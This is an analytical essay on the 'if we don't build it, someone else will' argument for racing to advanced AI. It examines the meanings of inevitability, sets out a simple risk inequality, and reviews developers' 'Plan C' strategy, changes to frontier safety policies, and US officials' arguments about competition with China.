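# "If we don't build it, someone else will" as a justification for racing to build advanced AI

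## What the argument says and the two meanings of "inevitable"

AI companies and governments use the argument "If we don't build it, someone else will" to justify building the most advanced AI, and building it quickly. "It" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI far beyond them. Many who make the argument grant that the technology is dangerous, but say the world would face the danger even if they stayed out. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a typical version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

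Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The other main frontier developers are OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta, where Alexandr Wang heads the AI work. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), Alberto judged that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch them. Among states, the United States and China lead, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) presumes they would be the parties to any race.

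Racing here means building faster, or with less care, than one would without rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as making decisions about frontier AI mainly in order to reach AGI before others do. Under either definition, a company can build AGI without racing, so an argument for building it is not necessarily an argument for racing.

With "we" standing for whichever company or country is speaking, the full argument runs roughly as follows:

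1. Someone will build AGI.
2. Someone will build it soon even if we stay out.
3. Whoever took our place would build it no more safely than we would, and perhaps less safely.
4. Our joining changes neither the date of arrival nor how the others behave.
5. So we should build it, and fast.

Hardly anyone states the whole list. Amodei's sentence covers the first two lines. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) records a popular version that adds the claim about safety: if we do not develop AGI, "a less scrupulous competitor" will. The claim that our joining changes nothing is the easiest to leave out, though much of the argument depends on it. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, analyzed the American version of the argument and found that advocates could defend a race even if it provoked China into one. He reports that they more commonly claim China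 would race anyway. That claim is the national form of line 4, and if it is false, the American effort might create the rival it was meant to beat.

### Eventual and near-term inevitability

Lines 1 and 2 are different claims, though they look like one claim at two levels of confidence and people use the word "inevitable" for both. Eventual inevitability means that someone will build the technology at some time, while near-term inevitability means that someone will build it at about the same early date whatever a given actor does. For example, you can be sure that people will one day land on Mars without knowing whether NASA's dropping out would delay the landing by a year or by a century.

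The best-known support for the eventual claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..." He reasons that general progress improves instruments and understanding until even a tiny effort is enough to develop something that nobody had made a priority.

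Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop the one technology that leads to it, even if other research continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but think its condition won't be met, because technological development will stop before the work is complete.

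Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive or who will build it. He is writing about the long run, and he says that the way research funding is directed can bring some capabilities sooner. He also allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time and place, or not at all. On his account, the results of having a capability may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and cultures in place when they do. The conjecture is therefore as compatible with AGI in 2228 as with AGI in 2028, and someone who wants to slow AI down can accept all of it.

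There are also looser versions. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, keeps the condition but widens "important basic capabilities" to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites "Gabor's Law", which drops the condition and holds that everything technologically possible is eventually realised. The paper lists this law among the reasons the industry presses on, alongside the claim that OpenAI or Meta would continue if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped. Even if Gabor's Law is true, it doesn't support that claim, because it would also hold if OpenAI and Meta stopped too and somebody else built the technology in the next century.

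Amodei's essay makes the same shift between meanings in two consecutive sentences. He writes that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably when people first learned to control fire. He then says that others would build it nearly as fast. But if powerful AI became inevitable when people learned to control fire, it was still several hundred thousand years away, so we can't infer from that inevitability whether one company's exit in 2026 would delay it by a week or a decade.

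Amodei has a separate reason for the near-term claim. He thinks powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that the economic and military rewards are too large for others to pass up. This is the right sort of reason, because if many groups know how to make powerful AI and can afford the data and computing power, the replacement lag (the extra time the world would take to reach a capability if one developer dropped out) should be short. The measured gaps between developers can help to show how short it is, which the examples of the transistor and fire don't do.

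The near-term claim also changes with the size of "we". It is most plausible for a single company with several close competitors. It is a much bigger claim for all American companies together, since the replacement would have to come from abroad, and bigger still for the United States and China together. Amodei's writing shows the difference. In January 2026 he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, and thought democracies could slow down only slightly, provided they kept chips and chipmaking equipment from autocracies. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He still held that not building AI at all deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The September sentence is compatible with believing that one company's exit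 would change little. But a call to slow down makes sense only if developers acting together can change the date, and to that extent he gives up near-term inevitability for the group.

Forecasts by the heads of AI companies cause further confusion, because these people run the projects whose results they are predicting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect several such forecasts, including Amodei's suggestion that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields might come "as early as 2026" and Hassabis's estimate of three to five years for human-level AI. The forecasts already take into account the companies' own work, and perhaps how it spurs competitors, so a short forecast is weak evidence that the date would stay the same if one of them stopped. Wang distinguishes between predicting superintelligence and calling it inevitable. In November 2026, as Common Dreams' *Urgent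 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, he announced that "superintelligence is arriving" and in the same post urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

### Excusable, required, or urgent

People draw at least three different conclusions from "someone else will", and each requires different premises. Even if the near-term claim is true of some company, the conclusions it is entitled to draw depend on which of those premises also hold.

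The most modest claim is that building is excusable. If another developer would produce the same system about as soon and with no more care, a company that joins the race seems to leave the world no worse off. Whether that is enough to clear the company morally is disputed, but the claim assumes fairly little about the facts.

The claim that we are *required* to build needs a further premise, that whoever replaced us would do worse. Katja Grace described this version in TIME in 2023 as the claim that if "we" don't sprint forward, "someone less responsible will". It depends on the builder making a large difference to the outcome. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the builder does. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says that with many actors able to build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". He points to safeguards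 against misuse, the care taken in training, and whether a developer will hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the case for a duty to build is stronger, but we can't also reassure ourselves that our own part makes no difference. A company is using two different arguments if it calls itself replaceable when critics ask about harm and indispensable when they ask why it exists.

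"Required" is also ambiguous when applied to states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the view that racing serves a nation's interest from the view that the nation morally ought to race. Only the moral view depends on the nation's victory being much better for the world. A government can hold the self-interested view while using moral language, so a listener in a third country has reason to ask which view it holds.

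The argument also implies that a country should move fast. In practice, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this means avoiding rules or voluntary limits that would slow its own frontier work, and trying to slow its competitors. Donald Trump drew this conclusion on 13 September 2026, when a reporter at the Irish Open asked him whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins."

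Eventual inevitability is no reason to hurry. If someone else would take fifteen years to build advanced AI, rushing gives up years that could be spent learning to build it safely. Near-term inevitability is a better reason, but not a sufficient one, because the benefit of our being ahead must also outweigh the harm from haste. Grace offers an analogy. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone could get across by stepping carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might try it. Even if he is right about Bob, his own sprint could break the ice and drown everyone.

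### A test for taking part

Grace lists the factors she thinks decide the matter, including how much going slower improves safety, how much the danger rises if others speed up, and how others respond. Much of this fits into one inequality, which is this report's own and not from the literature. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

Suppose taking part in the race raises our chance of building advanced AI first by q. Let r_o be the risk of disaster if another developer builds it first, and r_u the risk if we do. Taking part shifts a probability of q from the outcome with risk r_o to the outcome with risk r_u, so it lowers the overall risk of disaster by q × (r_o − r_u).

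Now the cost. Let d be the number of months by which our taking part brings arrival forward, and v the risk that each month of delay would have saved, for instance through safety research and testing. Taking part adds v × d. So it lowers the total risk only if

q × (r_o − r_u) > v × d

If q = 0.2, r_o = 0.30, r_u = 0.20 and v = 0.005, the gain is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.02, a reduction in risk of two percentage points. If our taking part makes advanced AI arrive two months earlier, the loss is 0.01, so taking part passes the test. If it arrives six months earlier, the loss is 0.03 and taking part fails. The gain and loss are equal at four months.

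Only the difference between the two risks counts. A company that would run a 20 per cent risk of disaster gets the same credit against a rival at 30 per cent as a company at 1 per cent gets against a rival at 11 per cent. If r_o equals r_u, the left side is zero for any value of q. Taking part is then at best harmless, which may excuse it but doesn't make it a duty. In these terms, near-term inevitability is the claim that d is close to zero, while eventual inevitability sets no useful limit on d.

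Strictly, d can't be zero if q is above zero and the rivals keep to their own schedules. Arriving first means arriving before the others would have, so whenever we win, the date comes earlier by the length of our lead. If our average lead when we win is L months, then d = q × L. Substituting this into the inequality cancels q, leaving r_o − r_u > v × L. With the numbers above, the inequality holds whenever our average lead is under 20 months.

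This result is rather generous to the developer, since even a modest edge in safety justifies joining if the field is close together. But it assumes that our joining doesn't make anyone else hurry. Suppose the average lead is five months. The direct effect on the date is then 0.2 × 5, or one month. If d is six, the other five months come from rivals who sped up because we joined, and those months defeat the case for joining. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the next developer is close behind and also account for how one more competitor changes everybody's pace.

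The value of v also matters, and the two camps disagree about how safety research works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, set out the case for a low value, which is that researchers need highly capable models to study, and perhaps to use as assistants, so slowing frontier development also slows safety work. Amodei now gives a reason for a higher value. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that current models are already a rich source of insight and that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) could "greatly reduce the risk". At v = 0.005, an extra year lowers the risk by six percentage points and two years lower it by twelve, which would take a 20 per cent risk down to 8 per cent. Neither side has measured v, and it is unlikely to be constant,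 because an extra month just before dangerous capabilities arrive may reduce the risk as much as many extra months now.

A developer can also apply the inequality to each increase in speed, rather than once to the whole decision to join. Suppose the failing case above, with q = 0.2 and d = 6, happens in two steps. Joining at a moderate pace gives q = 0.15 and brings arrival forward by two months. That gains 0.015 and loses 0.01, so it passes. Sprinting then adds only 0.05 to q and brings arrival forward by another four months, for a gain of 0.005 and a loss of 0.02. A developer in this position should take part but not race, and "someone else will build it" would be a fair defence of joining but a poor one of sprinting.

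The test counts only disasters, so it leaves out the benefit of curing diseases sooner. It also leaves out who holds power afterwards, unless a dictatorship with AGI counts as a disaster. And it treats r_o as fixed, although a new competitor may make the others more careless or shame them into taking more care.

The largest omission is the effect of our taking part on whether rivals agree to slow down. Suppose an agreement would give us two more years. At v = 0.005 that is worth 0.12, six times the gain from taking part in the example. If our taking part lowered the chance of such an agreement by 17 percentage points, that would cancel the gain even if d were zero. Taking part could also make an agreement more likely. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman agreed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said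 OpenAI would match the first step of Amodei's plan, which opens a company's systems to outside evaluators. It's hard to imagine him responding the same way to a company that had stayed out of the race.

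## The developers' case for staying at the frontier

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI lab. Altman wrote that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and by December the two had helped found OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

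In his email, Altman claims only that humanity will eventually develop AI, and Google might have needed five more years or fifty. He doesn't explain why Google would do it worse, although his plan for ownership suggests that he feared one company would keep the technology for itself. His argument is a decent one for founding a second lab, which could be worth having even if the goal were decades away, but it gives that lab no reason to hurry.

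OpenAI later wrote in its *Charter* (2018) that it must work at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". But it also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". So in 2018 OpenAI saw no point in beating a rival as careful as itself. In the terms of the test above, it would step aside once r_o was no higher than r_u.

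Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, adding a competitor to a field whose competition already worried them. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic justified this mainly by the needs of research, arguing that many of the most serious safety problems "might only arise with near-human-level systems", so people without access to such systems could make little progress on them. It acknowledged that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The essay forecasts fast progress for the field as a whole but does not claim that progress would be just as fast without Anthropic.

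In January 2026, Anthropic called its decision to develop advanced AI a "calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote to describe how its model Claude should think and behave. It argued that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The argument is openly conditional, but "regardless" could mean that others will build powerful AI soon or only that they will build it eventually. The bet makes sense only if they will build it soon. If holding back would give the world thirty more years to prepare, it would be strange to give up that time to have a more safety-focused developer in the lead.

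Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, states that reading most clearly, claiming that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". Amodei also argues that a general halt would fail because nobody has a meaningful way to enforce one on authoritarian states. He does allow for a slight slowdown, in which democracies gain a buffer of time by withholding chips and can "spend" it on building more carefully. The idea that a developer can build up a lead and later use it this way is central to the developers' case.

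### What a lead could buy

Developers argue that moving fast now gives them time to be careful later. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. It can stop when its system is about to become dangerous, work on safety for nearly six months, and still release first. A developer in second place can't delay the first release by pausing, because the leader decides when that happens.

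Developers also argue that being at the frontier makes their caution more effective. If the worst problems appear only in very capable systems, a month of research on those systems may accomplish more than a month on today's. *Core Views* makes this argument, and safety researchers inside the companies give it more often than any other. It is a strong argument, since nobody can test for a behaviour that no existing model can produce. However, it supports having access to frontier models, which isn't the same as pushing the frontier forward. A lab that matched its rivals' models a few weeks later would lose little of its ability to do this research, and outside researchers could do some of the same work if developers gave them access.

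Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, attributes a much stronger line to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list of complaints containing this line in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The research argument doesn't support the line if it is meant literally, because a developer in second place could still study dangerous models, though being first matters for deciding when the world gets them.

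Developers also claim that a careful leader can shape rules and habits across the industry, and there is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a mostly hostile critique, the pseudonymous writer CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. In reply to Calvin, Amodei offered examples including the company's support for export controls and for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, its delay in releasing its Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to firms based in China. thezvi accepts that such steps came at substantial cost to Anthropic. He also notes in *AI #197* that in late 2026 Amodei was setting out five things that AI legislation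 should include. It's reasonable to think that lawmakers listen to Amodei more closely because he runs a leading company.

The last part of the case is that a lab would lose revenue, staff and influence by leaving the frontier. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. If it stopped, customers would move to competitors. Many staff would follow, including some of the people most worried about the technology, and governments would consult the labs that remained. Anthropic also acknowledges there that commercial success brings competitive pressure, and that it must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires. That would be hard to do, because a company that needs its revenue to do good will usually find a reason to keep it for another year.

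### "Against SURA": Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest recent defence of staying in the race. He is not an AI developer, and his first choice would be for everyone to stop. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts strategies for surviving advanced AI into two categories, adapting a longer list from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

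Plan A is a global pause on AI development, lasting decades if possible. People would use the time to solve alignment, increase human intelligence, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. The plan needs public awareness, politicians who understand the problem, and technology to check that nobody is cheating.

Plan C is for a world that fails to get such a pause. It depends on companies that are "alignment-pilled", meaning persuaded that alignment is a serious problem that they must solve. It goes as follows:

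1. The careful companies get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can.
2. When their systems are on the brink of superintelligence, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They "burn the lead", putting the whole of it into alignment research with the help of those very advanced systems.
4. Just before the first careless company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

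Alexander calls this "a dangerous plan", but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't stop in time.

A made-up example shows what the agreement between careful companies adds. Suppose two careful companies, A and B, will reach the brink in January and March, and a careless one, C, will reach it in July. If A and B both wait for C, A has six months for alignment research and B has four. If B refuses to wait, A has only two months before B's release. If A quits, B can still use its four months, so the world loses some preparation but Plan C is still possible. If B quits too, C is the first to reach the brink, and nobody spends any time there on safety. The harm a careful company does by leaving therefore depends on whether another careful company is close behind it.

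Alexander uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to mean the view that stopping is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. On this view, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect rivals to continue. Employees who take it seriously must quit those companies, even if they work on alignment or think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

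Alexander objects that these demands fall on exactly the people Plan C relies on. He thinks Plan C benefits from companies that take alignment seriously, a large lead for those companies, confidence that they will use up the lead when the time comes, and good alignment teams. A company that follows SURA gives away its lead. Employees who follow it weaken the alignment team and leave the company without the people most likely to insist on a pause at the crucial moment. Careless companies ignore SURA and lose nothing. In a summary of the post, thezvi, who disagrees with it, says Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so he expects Plan C to account for a large share of the futures in which humanity survives. He even thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely.

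Alexander's argument is partly a history of his own community. He says that until about 2023, people who worried about AI thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, they moved effort towards Plan A, which he thinks was right. He now thinks they have gone too far, and that newcomers either don't know Plan C was ever an option or think it is a plot by people who want to go faster.

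In an exchange that thezvi reproduces in abridged form, Alexander tells Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that "a really good" version of Plan C+, one of the variants he groups under Plan C, has at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Asked about the number, Alexander explains that he puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent, and that a really good Plan C+ would be a much better world than he expects, so its risk should be a little under half of that. Habryka finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

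I don't think the 90 per cent figure can carry much weight here.

This estimate comes from adjusting one guess by another, and it applies only if the plan is carried out very well, which Alexander himself doesn't expect. thezvi doubts that the companies would carry it out competently, judging by how they behave now, though he agrees that it's possible in principle to patch today's methods together until AI systems can take over the alignment research.

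The three planks also don't match what most people who call for stopping would actually bring about. If every careful company and employee stopped at once, Plan C would fail. One researcher resigning in public is a much smaller loss, and might win some support for a pause. thezvi accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C but expects the reasonable ones to help it on balance. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for a conditional pause, in which a company resumes training if nobody follows.

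Alexander has since restated his order of preference in a reply to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin had argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts in practice to an openly nationalist race. In a passage of the reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander writes that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one. That is a large concession, because without a pause at the brink, Plan C is just a race in which careful people are ahead.

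### Rivals enter the safety policies

Whether companies would stop developing AI if it became too dangerous depends partly on their written commitments, which since 2023 have become more conditional on what rivals do.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, but not because of an ordinary competitor. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, also set limits that did not depend on how far ahead competitors were. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that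 risk was "high" or lower.

Anthropic added a provision about ordinary competitors in October 2024, in a footnote to the second version of its policy. Anthropic said that if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

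OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

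This clause is the most defensible form of "someone else will build it" because a rival has already built the system, so OpenAI doesn't need to predict whether or when one will. But it still depends on a claim about marginal risk that can easily be false. A second dangerous system gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, and may be cheaper or more capable than the first. The requirement to stay above the rival's standard is also weaker than it seems, because the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone else.

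Anthropic went furthest in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Calvin, whose description thezvi reproduces, says the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now separates the safeguards it will pursue whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and it commits to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

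Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to convince others of the case for stopping. Governments had become less interested in regulating. Some of the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models were close to impossible for one company to put in place alone. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

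Kaplan is claiming that advanced AI will be built soon whatever Anthropic does. A pause by Anthropic would help nobody only if it neither delayed dangerous systems by a useful amount nor persuaded anyone else to wait. The other reasons don't depend on such a strong claim. For example, a company can discover that a safeguard is impossible to build whether its nearest rival is a week or a decade behind.

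The old and new wording differ mainly in what triggers a pause. In 2023, the trigger depended on how Anthropic's models compared with its safeguards. In 2026, it also depends on how Anthropic compares with its competitors. You can read this as Anthropic adopting Plan C, since a developer can't give up a lead it doesn't have. But a significant lead is least likely when the race is closest. Two careful companies could each conclude that neither is far enough ahead to pause, and both keep going, even though together they are months ahead of everyone else.

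Plan C deals with this through the agreement among careful companies, but Anthropic has promised less on this point than it might have. Protesters planned to ask AI companies in March 2026 to commit to stopping if every other company did. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 424* (2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest but its new policy did not include an explicit commitment.

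### What must be true for the case to hold

Taking part in the race lowers the total risk only if q × (r_o − r_u) > v × d. Plan C changes both sides of this inequality. A company that wins normally brings the date forward by the length of its lead. If it uses up its whole lead before releasing, it releases at about the time its rival would have, so winning brings the date forward by almost nothing. The remaining part of d, called a here, is the number of months by which the company's presence sped up the others.

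On the other side, the company's advantage in safety now comes largely from the lead itself. Let L be the length of the lead in months, and w the risk that each month of work at the brink removes. Then r_o − r_u is w × L, and taking part passes the test if

q × w × L > v × a

With q = 0.2 and v = 0.005 as before, setting w = 0.02 makes a month at the brink worth four months now. A five-month lead then produces a gain of 0.2 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.02, which is enough to offset the company's having hurried its rivals by up to four months. If a month at the brink is worth no more than a month now, the gain offsets hurrying them by only one month.

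The length of the lead matters just as much. CA23, who also takes Anthropic's strategy to be racing to the brink and then using up its lead, thinks the company will probably have less than a month to use. With L = 1, the gain falls to 0.004, and the case fails if Anthropic's presence has sped up its rivals by more than about 24 days. A company's case would be stronger if it were safer for reasons unrelated to its lead, such as better protection against misuse. But then it should base the case on those reasons and stop presenting the lead as the point of racing.

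The case also depends on the company stopping when the time comes. Suppose there is only an even chance that it does, and that otherwise it releases at once and no more safely than its rival would have. That removes half of the 0.02. In the cases where the company wins and doesn't wait, the date also comes forward by five months, which subtracts another 0.0025. That leaves 0.0075, so the case holds only if the company has hurried its rivals by no more than a month and a half, down from four months. On these numbers, a believable promise to pause would strengthen the case more than two extra months of lead would with the chance of stopping still even. Even a sincere company could miss the moment to stop, because it has to recognise the brink before crossing it and know roughly how far behind the careless companies are.

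The two halves of the developers' case are in tension. The claim that "others will do so nearly as fast" is most convincing when rivals are close behind, but then the leader has hardly any lead to give up. A long lead gives Plan C time to work but makes it harder to argue that stopping would change nothing. Both halves can hold if the close rivals are careful and the careless ones are several months further back. In that case, though, the careful companies together have most of the power over when advanced AI arrives, and they most need an agreement with each other.

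## The governments' case for not letting a rival state get there first

An agreement among careful American companies to stop before building the most advanced AI would not bind anyone in China. Many American officials think Chinese developers and the Chinese state would probably keep going, so the US should not stop either. They argue that whoever controls the most advanced AI may gain lasting military and economic power over everyone else, and that an American pause would hand that power to a rival without making the world any safer.

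Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this argument, trace it to four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI, or probably will.

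According to this argument, AGI could give a country a decisive advantage because it could do most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems might speed up research and economic growth so much that the country that owned them could overwhelm others militarily.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view with invented payoffs. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who sees the contest this way can sincerely wish that nobody were racing and still refuse to stop.

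Companies that make this argument worry mostly about careless competitors, while officials worry more about what kind of government would control AGI. Officials would fear a Chinese AGI even if Chinese engineers were more careful than American ones, because a dictatorship with a perfectly obedient AGI might be able to keep power permanently.

The test for taking part when rivals keep to their own schedules, r_o − r_u > v × L, also applies to countries if domination by a hostile state counts as a disaster. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind the United States, or 13 or 14 if it couldn't follow closely. If the United States dropped out, China would have nobody to follow, so 14 is the better figure here. At the earlier figure of half a percentage point of risk per month, a 14-month delay is worth seven points. An American who thinks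 a Chinese victory is ten points likelier to end in disaster than an American one therefore has a good reason not to drop out, but not yet a reason to go as fast as possible.

### From *Situational Awareness* to the AI Action Plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the national argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Like the companies, he wanted a lead large enough for America to slow down and make superintelligence safe.

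In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had used the same comparison in 2015 for what became OpenAI.

Vice President JD Vance was less certain when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him in May 2025 whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI.

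In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*, which said "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The administration argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared the contest to the space race. That comparison is milder than it sounds, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon.

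### The answers to the calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, officials had to apply the argument to an actual proposal. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, besides saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Trump claimed the next day that winning would help address the risks, and complained of "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". In posts reproduced in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

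Trump hardly needs the premise that someone else will build advanced AI. People usually offer that premise to excuse building something dangerous, and he mostly denies the danger. In November 2026 he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good", which would be a reason to build it even without competition from China. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) gives the longer text, in which he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

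Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, relies more directly on the argument about competition with China. On 13 September he told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he used the same argument against a very different proposal, a moratorium, which he ruled out because "we will lose our edge to China".

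Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China doesn't slow down. A complete moratorium would erase the lead in seven months. A rule that slowed American progress by 10 per cent would take 70 months, or nearly six years, to do so. A rule that held back each finished model for a month of testing would cut the lead in released models to six months and leave it there. The risk of China catching up is a serious objection to a long moratorium, but a fairly weak one to a month of testing.

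In the same remarks, reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and added, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Vance made a similar point that week, telling AI executives, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, wrote that he would support companies that chose to slow down and that they should "stop pretending" they needed permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

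These statements don't fit well with the warnings about China. If America would lose its lead in a six-month slowdown, it would lose it whether Congress ordered the slowdown or the companies chose it. Johnson and Sacks may expect a voluntary slowdown to be short, or not to happen at all. Otherwise, they object to government control of the industry, and they would have to defend that objection without appealing to China.

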